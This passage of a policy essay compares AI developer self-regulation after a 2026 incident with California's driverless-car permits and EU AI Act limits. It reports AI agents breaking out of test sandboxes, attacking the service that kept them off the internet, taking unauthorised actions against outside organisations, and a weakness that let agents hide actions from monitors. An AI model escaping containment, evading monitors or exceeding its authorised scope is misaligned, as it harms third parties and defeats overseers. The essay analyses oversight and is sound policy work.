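Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the study could cover and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR states that, apart from cuts METR labelled, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its choices in drafting and redaction.

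Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and who decided to carry on, therefore comes from OpenAI. METR has since called for deeper inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the causes. The inquiries could take weeks or months.

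### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI wrote in August that immediately after the incident it had paused its frontier models in research settings where they could execute code. On 18 August it announced a wider measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes this pause to the break-in and to preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. That level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for different dangerous capabilities.

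Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Meanwhile, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A framework written for weaker models may well need rewriting, but OpenAI was setting the threshold it would have to obey just as one of its models seemed to be reaching it.

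In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

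During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort. The company has also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

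On 28 September, during the pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Restarting training did not by itself reverse the release decision.

These decisions count in favour of self-regulation. OpenAI says its new standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The September pause is better evidence of restraint than the August one because no victim had come forward first and the company had already contained the problem. But OpenAI also chose the conditions for restarting, ran the tests and judged the results, and most people outside the company learned of the restart three weeks later.

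### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two internal bodies for setting operational limits on its AI systems. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee ranks above it and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

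The committee dates from May 2024, when its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left the committee that September, and OpenAI has since described it as an independent board committee. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

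The committee is a standing body with considerable powers on paper. A memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 allows it to require safeguards and to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Kolter may attend meetings of the for-profit company's board without being a member.

The committee's record is much harder to judge. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's incident report describes the committee as providing oversight and lists its review among the safety processes the remediation went through. On-call staff made the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

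A veto over releases would not have helped much in July, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. The committee could perhaps have required stricter testing conditions, but only if somebody had told it that agents were breaking out of their test environments. Directors who meet from time to time depend on management for that information. They also cannot give one problem the continuous attention that James Landis regarded as the source of expertise.

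### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of protection to which the companies agreed:

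1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and that prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the company's board to oversee safety.

OpenAI already had some version of the first, second and fourth layers in July. These did not prevent the break-in, but the accord might still raise standards at companies that had less in place. The external auditor is the layer most likely to change anything at OpenAI. But the accord is voluntary and seems to carry no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out. Trump has presented it as the industry policing itself.

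Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. His post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), names four officials to lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the post does not mention.

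The Force held its first meeting in mid-October, adopted a charter, and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. These details come from the conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), which also quotes Clayton as saying the group had agreed on a path for making sure companies implement the accord. The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have. If the count began with the announcement, its report would be due in early February 2027.

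So far the Force looks more like a coordinating committee with a deadline than a standing body of experts. Its leaders all have other demanding jobs, and Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry. El Cronista found nothing in the official announcements that gives the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Its strongest connection to real powers may be through Ferguson, since the FTC has opened an investigation of the AI companies under existing law.

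The accord itself has had some effect, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have cited it when admitting outside evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator that works inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

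Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary outside testing falls short. Until recently, outsiders often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can do harm inside the company long before then, as the research model did in July. Much of the risk also lies in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and someone who only tests the model cannot see these. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from embedded evaluation, but the break-in supports its case because no test of a finished product could have caught it.

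Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

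Whether Accenture counts as an independent evaluator depends on the definition of independence. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may well meet that standard, but the two companies run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators asked for a stricter rule barring embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the companies they assess.

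In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if other employees believe the two, they will be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and embedded evaluation relies heavily on frank conversations with staff.

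On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that promise, which was earlier and stronger than the accord. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may still widen.

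The main dispute has been over publication. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

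The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who sees how one of them trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival, and that some of the details could help attackers. But outsiders often need the same facts to judge the risk, so the company with the most to lose from a bad report can have a legitimate reason to remove them. A rule that evaluators must at least disclose that something was removed, as METR did in August, solves part of the problem.

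Publication is also the only pressure most of these evaluators can apply. They can examine a model and warn about it, but the pledges do not give them the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that Congress should make embedded reviewers compulsory right away and leave the larger design of regulation to a commission. A legal requirement would prevent a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient, though lawmakers would still have to decide who pays and who publishes.

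### Knowledge, speed and the conflict of interest

The best reason to let developers set limits is that they know their systems and can shut them down. On 19 July OpenAI stopped the test less than six hours after an alert. In September it paused training within days, without a hearing or an application to a court. An outside agency would have needed to learn of the problem, understand it and issue an order. To reconstruct the events of a single week, METR's specialist investigators needed three visits, more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI and a great deal of help from AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

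However, the same incident shows that a developer can fail to learn what it is in a position to know. In May and June, people at OpenAI had the relevant facts between them but did not put them together. Hugging Face, with none of OpenAI's inside knowledge, disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. When OpenAI did act quickly, it was too late to protect anyone outside the company.

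The evidence that a conflict of interest caused OpenAI's mistake is weaker than it looks. A company that sells AI models loses time and money whenever it stops a test, but the on-call staff of 27 June may have misjudged an unfamiliar situation. AISI, which has no models to sell, also let agents loose on the internet that month because it had underestimated them. A public body with the same information and habits could have made OpenAI's mistake.

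The conflict is more worrying when people have time to think about the consequences. OpenAI decided how soon to restart its cyber tests after agents had taken over a server, and restarted them two days after finding out. It also decided which parts of the incident METR could study, leaving out its own conduct, and when its research environments were safe enough for training to resume. None of these decisions had to be made within the hour, so speed is a weak reason for leaving them to the developer alone.

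That suggests dividing the job. Developers would keep the power to stop a system at once, and a duty to do so when in doubt, as in the 30-minute rule. Someone else would have to approve any restart after a serious incident. But each extra day of waiting would delay useful research as well as risky research, and a cautious reviewer might never be satisfied. A company that needed permission to restart might also hesitate to stop, or to report an incident that would lead to a stop. Approval would therefore have to be quick, and required only after incidents serious enough to justify it.

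The reviewer would also need to check the repairs itself. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

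## California's permits for driverless cars

California already requires companies to get outside approval before restarting one kind of suspended AI system, the driverless car. Once the state suspends a company's permit, its cars must stay off the road until officials are satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. The state also decides in advance where, when and in what conditions each company's cars may drive themselves.

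### Two agencies and a series of permits

In 2012, the state legislature allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads, and in 2018 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed cars with no driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The DMV decides whether a company's cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

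The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, explains what the DMV and the CPUC each review. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The CPUC then checks that the company has its DMV permit and insurance, and reviews its passenger safety plan. The plan includes how passengers find the right car, how they reach a person for help, and what the company does if someone outside the car is hostile.

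A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to the DMV for a deployment permit, which covers any commercial service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, an ordinary car needs 50,000 test miles in each phase and a heavy truck needs 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The CPUC has a parallel series of permits. A company in a pilot programme may carry passengers but needs a deployment permit to charge them. Both permits come in versions with and without a safety driver. In February 2022, the CPUC (2022) let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, start charging for rides with a safety driver present.

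A permit to run cars without a safety driver applies only within an operational design domain. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as the operating conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including the surroundings, the time of day and the type of road or traffic. The company proposes the domain and the DMV approves or refuses it. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the domains in force in March 2025, and they varied a great deal:

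| Company and permit | Places | Hours | Weather and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide, driverless testing | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | Clear, cloudy or light rain; 50 mph |
| Mercedes-Benz, deployment | Freeways in four urban areas, and two interstate routes | Daytime | No heavy fog, heavy smoke, snowstorms or flooding; 40 mph |
| Nuro, deployment | San Mateo and Santa Clara counties | Any time | Fair weather, including light rain and moderate fog; 25–35 mph |
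| Waymo, deployment | Much of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | Any time | All rain and fog; all speeds |

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. The limit is therefore more like removing an AI agent's payment tool than telling the agent not to pay.

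Domains usually start small. Cruise's first paid service ran on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 mph (Insurance Journal, 2022). Waymo's paid driverless service began with San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023. It expanded to parts of Los Angeles in 2024, to San José in 2025 and to more of Northern and Southern California in August 2026. For each expansion, Waymo needed a new approval from the DMV and then a CPUC decision on its safety plan. For the latest one, the CPUC's approval came almost nine months after the DMV's.

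The split between the agencies can leave an objector without a forum. San Diego's transit authority protested against the latest expansion because stalled Waymo cars might block its buses and trolleys, and because it wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff ruled the protest out of scope because their job was only to check the passenger safety plan. The DMV judges whether cars are safe on the road, and the full commission sets policy in a separate proceeding. Limiting objections in this way is reasonable, since a company could hardly plan a service if every city could reopen the question at every step. The staff also asked Waymo for more detail on how it protects people during major disruptions. But a city's formal role in the DMV's process is mostly to be notified of where and when the cars will run.

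### Cruise in 2023

In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request for a citywide service, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, sometimes for hours. The city also asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before any expansion, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August the CPUC nonetheless allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock.

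Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke the permit but had no power to do anything milder. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly paper. This was probably a sensible response to cars that were mostly a nuisance, though it depended on Cruise's consent. A smaller fleet also makes a crash less likely, but it doesn't change how any one car behaves in a crash.

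On 2 October, at about 9:30 p.m., a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) gives this sequence of events:

1. The Cruise car braked hard and came to a complete stop.
2. It then tried to pull over while the pedestrian was underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.
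3. On 3 October, Cruise showed officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol a video from the car's cameras. The video ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again.
4. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the rest of the footage.
5. Cruise's fuller video reached the DMV on 13 October.
6. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, with immediate effect.

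The third step depended on information that Cruise controlled. For part of October, the DMV was deciding whether Cruise's cars should stay on the road without knowing the most important fact about the crash. Whether Cruise meant to mislead the DMV affects how much blame it deserves, but an honest mistake would have left the DMV equally misinformed. The missing footage explains only part of the delay, because the permits remained in force for another 11 days after the DMV received it.

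The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for suspending Cruise's driverless permits. The two for deployment were that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The two for driverless testing were that Cruise's acts or omissions had made its testing an unreasonable risk and that public safety required an immediate suspension. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

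None of these grounds involved Cruise leaving its approved area, hours or speeds. An operational design domain limits where, when and how fast a car drives, but does little to prevent bad decisions within those limits. Regulators also normally want a failing car to pull over, and the DMV asks companies in its rules to explain how the car will move out of traffic lanes where practicable. Pulling over suits most breakdowns, but it was dangerous here because someone was under the car.

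Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the business, and in February 2025 the company announced that the passenger service would not return. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists Cruise's passenger permits as suspended. Losing access to the market was a severe penalty, and other companies have good reason to consider it when they deal with the DMV.

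By June 2026 the DMV had taken formal action against only one other company, Pony.ai. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which made the driving system misjudge its location and shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

### The rules since April 2026

New rules give the DMV the power it lacked in August 2023 to order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours, or to require a safety driver in the car. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard, defined as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can have the restriction lifted by submitting data that satisfies the DMV. It can also ask for a hearing, but the DMV's director or a DMV employee conducts it, and the request does not suspend an immediate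 order.

When a driverless car broke a traffic law, police had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data. However, according to the California State Assembly paper, the rules set no penalty for a notice and leave it unclear what the DMV will do with one. A human driver would pay a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence.

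It makes some sense to treat violations as evidence of a fault rather than as offences. A ticket concerns one driver, but the same software may drive a whole fleet, so a single illegal turn can reveal a fault in every car. Such a fault calls for a restriction or a repair, but the rules don't set how many notices would lead to either.

The new rules also let local officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area in an emergency. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, and it must answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows why these rules matter. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo later told the CPUC that it knew of two cases at the height of the outage in which first responders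 had moved its cars by hand.

The DMV still approves applications mainly on the basis of the information and certifications that companies submit. The central document is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the argument, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews this description.

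According to the same document, the DMV stopped collecting reports of every "disengagement" (when the self-driving mode switches off) because it agreed with companies that the reports offered little insight into safety. Companies had complained that the reports included routine and precautionary interventions. The DMV now asks companies to report system failures, cars stranded in traffic, miles driven and, during testing, hard braking. This information is probably better, but it still comes from the companies.

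The rule on crash data has a similar weakness. Companies must equip each car to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the footage that Cruise left out showed what its car did afterwards. The DMV can ask for more than this, and it can suspend a company that misleads it or fails to answer. A credible report from the public or another agency is enough for it to start asking questions. These powers would have helped in 2023, but only after someone outside Cruise had realised that something was missing.

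The rules also define narrowly which changes need approval. A company needs approval before it adds a vehicle model, a type of road or a new area, changes its hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. Software updates are not on the list. An update that adds an undisclosed self-driving function can lead to suspension, but a company can apparently revise much of how the car drives without a new permit. This makes it easier to fix faults, but the DMV's approval and the company's test miles may then relate to an older version of the driving software.

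Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these DMV rules leave the CPUC's requirements for robotaxis unchanged. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver and six could test without one. Waymo is the only company on the CPUC's list with an active permit for paid driverless service. Its rival Zoox was offering free rides in San Francisco in the summer, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. In May, Nuro received permission to test driverless Lucid SUVs at up to 45 mph in two counties.

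### From cars to general-purpose agents

Parts of this permit system would transfer easily to AI agents. A permit for an agent that pays invoices could begin with known suppliers and small sums, then expand as the deployer showed low error rates, as Waymo's area grew city by city. A regulator could also restrict the agent without banning it, by lowering the spending cap or requiring human approval again. This option matters because an agency that can only shut a business down will hesitate to act, and may end up negotiating, as the DMV did with Cruise.

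The comparison is weaker for agents that can do almost anything on a computer. The DMV's rules define driving as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. California can therefore approve a driverless system without approving any judgement about the purpose of a trip. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million has to decide for itself what to pursue, and may write new software to do it. Driverless cars also inherited a traffic code that lawmakers had developed over generations, while most of what a general-purpose agent does is not covered by any equivalent code.

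Listing the conditions for agents would also be hard. The DMV can ask about fog and snow in advance because they are known to make driving harder. With agents, people have tended to discover the relevant conditions afterwards, as AISI and OpenAI did in July 2026 with tasks that were, or seemed, impossible to complete legitimately. Few people would have thought to list that condition on a permit. Unlike a driverless car, an agent may also look for a way around its limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the service that kept them off the internet.

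California measures each fleet's experience in miles, which provide a common but limited measure of safety. If a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, and crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, because a fleet with that rate would have a clean record one time in twenty. For the 50,000 miles that California requires, that is about one serious crash every 17,000 miles, which would be terrible driving. The test phase can therefore weed out only very bad systems. Use after testing provides much stronger evidence. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and a clean record over that distance would lower the upper limit on the crash rate to one in about 20 million miles, if the software had stayed the same.

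AI agents have no obvious unit of activity comparable to the miles a car drives. A regulator could count the payments an invoice agent makes and work out how many went wrong. It would learn little by combining those payments with the actions of an agent programming unsupervised, where one action may be harmless and the next may expose a company's passwords. This is a reason to grant permits for particular uses first, and to be cautious about applying California's approach to a frontier model that customers can use for anything.

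California can reduce the size of a company's driverless fleet, and a limit on the number of AI agents would work in the same way. Such a limit could be useful when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, but it may not reduce harm proportionally. OpenAI's agents pooled what they had learned, and a single sustained effort accounted for most of the trouble in AISI's test, so half as many agents could still have caused most of the damage.

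The largest difference between cars and AI agents may be that a car has a physical location. It has a licence plate, a police officer can impound it, and bystanders can see what it does. When Cruise's video stopped too early, the DMV could learn the rest from another agency because the crash had happened on a public street. Hugging Face noticed it was under attack but did not know whose agents were responsible. Even the two-minute emergency order would be useless to a company in that position until it could identify the operator. A permit system for agents would therefore need an equivalent of the licence plate that works even on agents trying to hide their origin.

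## Limits written into law in the European Union and China

The European Union and China have written general limits and left expert bodies to interpret them, advise on them or turn them into technical standards. California's DMV, by contrast, approves a separate limit for each company's cars. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains outright bans but no special rules for AI agents. China issued a policy in May 2026 that groups agents' decisions by how much say the user must have, but the policy is not a law and does not specify which decisions belong in each group.

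### A ban on live face recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act, in its original 2024 version, prohibits eight practices, including inferring employees' emotions at work and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most restrict uses of AI. Some have exceptions, so not all are red lines in the strict sense of absolute prohibitions.

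The ban with the most elaborate exceptions is on police use of live face recognition and similar techniques. In the Act's terms, it covers the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Each part of that phrase narrows the ban:

| Part of the ban | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Running the system | Making or selling it |
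| Real-time | Matching people as they pass, without significant delay | Searching recorded footage later, which has separate and lighter rules |
| Remote biometric identification | Picking people out by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement | Checking that someone is who they claim to be |
| Publicly accessible spaces | Streets, stations, shops and stadiums | Private homes and websites |
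| Law enforcement | The police and anyone acting for them | A shop looking for known shoplifters, which data protection law covers |

Police may still use such a system where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. To search for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
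3. To find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes in an annex to the Act, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Even then, the police need a national law that allows it, because each member state decides whether to permit these exceptions. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. For each use, they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, with limits on the time, the area and the people they are looking for. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also notify two regulators of each use. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on a match alone.

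The authorisation works like a permit for a single operation. Unlike California's DMV, which judges whether a driving system is safe enough for a whole area, a court under Article 5 judges whether one search is worth the intrusion. To do this well, the court needs technical facts such as the system's error rate. If cameras compare 100,000 passers-by with a photograph of one missing child, and the system wrongly matches one face in a thousand, it will flag about 100 people who are not the child. A judge can take this into account only if specialists have measured the error rate in similar conditions and reported it honestly.

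A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But this particular ban applies mainly to public authorities, and each member state decides to what extent they can be fined, so the police in some countries may not face the Act's largest fine. Enforcement there would depend mostly on courts refusing authorisations and ruling on abuses.

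### The AI Office, the AI Board and the scientific panel

National authorities enforce most of Article 5. For general-purpose AI models, the Act gives the job to the European Commission, which acts through three specialised bodies with very different powers:

- The AI Office is a department of the Commission. It supervises developers, tests models and prepares the Commission's decisions.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates the national authorities and gives the Commission opinions and recommendations, but cannot give orders to a developer.
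- The scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects for their current technical knowledge. They may not depend on any AI developer. They advise the AI Office on what models can do and how to evaluate them.

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), explains that these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or designated by the Commission. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

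Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model through a software interface or the source code. It can require the developer to comply with the AI Act or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU.

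The scientific panel has none of these powers. Its strongest instrument is the qualified alert, which works as follows:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office a reasoned alert that sets out the facts and names the developer's point of contact.
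3. The Commission informs the AI Board and may then use its powers to investigate.
4. If the documents it obtains are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.
5. If the concern proves serious, the Commission can require the developer to act. It may talk to the developer first and accept binding commitments instead.

The panel's control ends after the second step. It cannot order a test, a fine or a withdrawal, and the Act does not oblige the Commission to investigate. To get information from a developer, the panel has to ask the Commission to request it. However, the alert is harder to ignore than ordinary advice because it comes in writing from experts the Commission chose.

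The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened three weeks before these powers took effect, but they might not have made much difference anyway. The panel would have needed to know about a problem that OpenAI's own senior staff had apparently missed, and the procedure is better suited to acting over weeks than within hours. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which seems to cover the research prototype behind most of the attack. The Commission would have had a stronger claim to authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on the market and developers of models with systemic risk must also address risks that arise during development.

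The AI Office mainly supervises models, while an agent is a system built on a model. If different companies make the agent and the model, a national authority may be responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this split to delay intervention in some cases. They also doubt that governments can easily pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents, so the AI Office could have sufficient legal powers but lack the staff to use them.

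### An invoice agent under EU law

The AI Act does not define an agent, an omission Nannini and colleagues consider deliberate. Legislators defined an AI system by what it does so that the definition would not need updating whenever engineers changed the design. Agents fall within that definition, but this alone brings few obligations. Most of the Act's detailed requirements for systems, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk ones, and a system is high-risk mainly because of what it is for. An annex lists eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

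Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine categories. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk. An accounting agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments is not, unless it also judges whether people are creditworthy. On this classification, an invoice agent falls in the same legal category whether it needs approval for every payment or can use the company's bank account freely. The Act therefore leaves the deployer to set the most important operational limit on that agent, which is how freely it can make payments.

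Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. They advise companies to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also discuss enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model rather than through instructions to it. These are one group's interpretations, and as of early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Its helpdesk described its own thinking on them as "only preliminary". Legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

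On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the Commission, one made up of its chief scientific advisers and the other concerned with the ethics of science and technology, proposed a different way of deciding which AI systems need the most care. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends that lower-risk applications move faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse get stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. The two groups also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that build them, and they warn against weakening existing legislation.

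Autonomy and reversibility would distinguish the two invoice agents. A draft payment is easy to cancel, but money sent to a fraudster's account may be gone within minutes. The Act already requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome when it adds uses to the high-risk list, which it can do without new legislation. But it can add uses only within the list's eight areas, which don't include ordinary business payments. Adding those would probably take an amendment by Parliament and the member states' governments.

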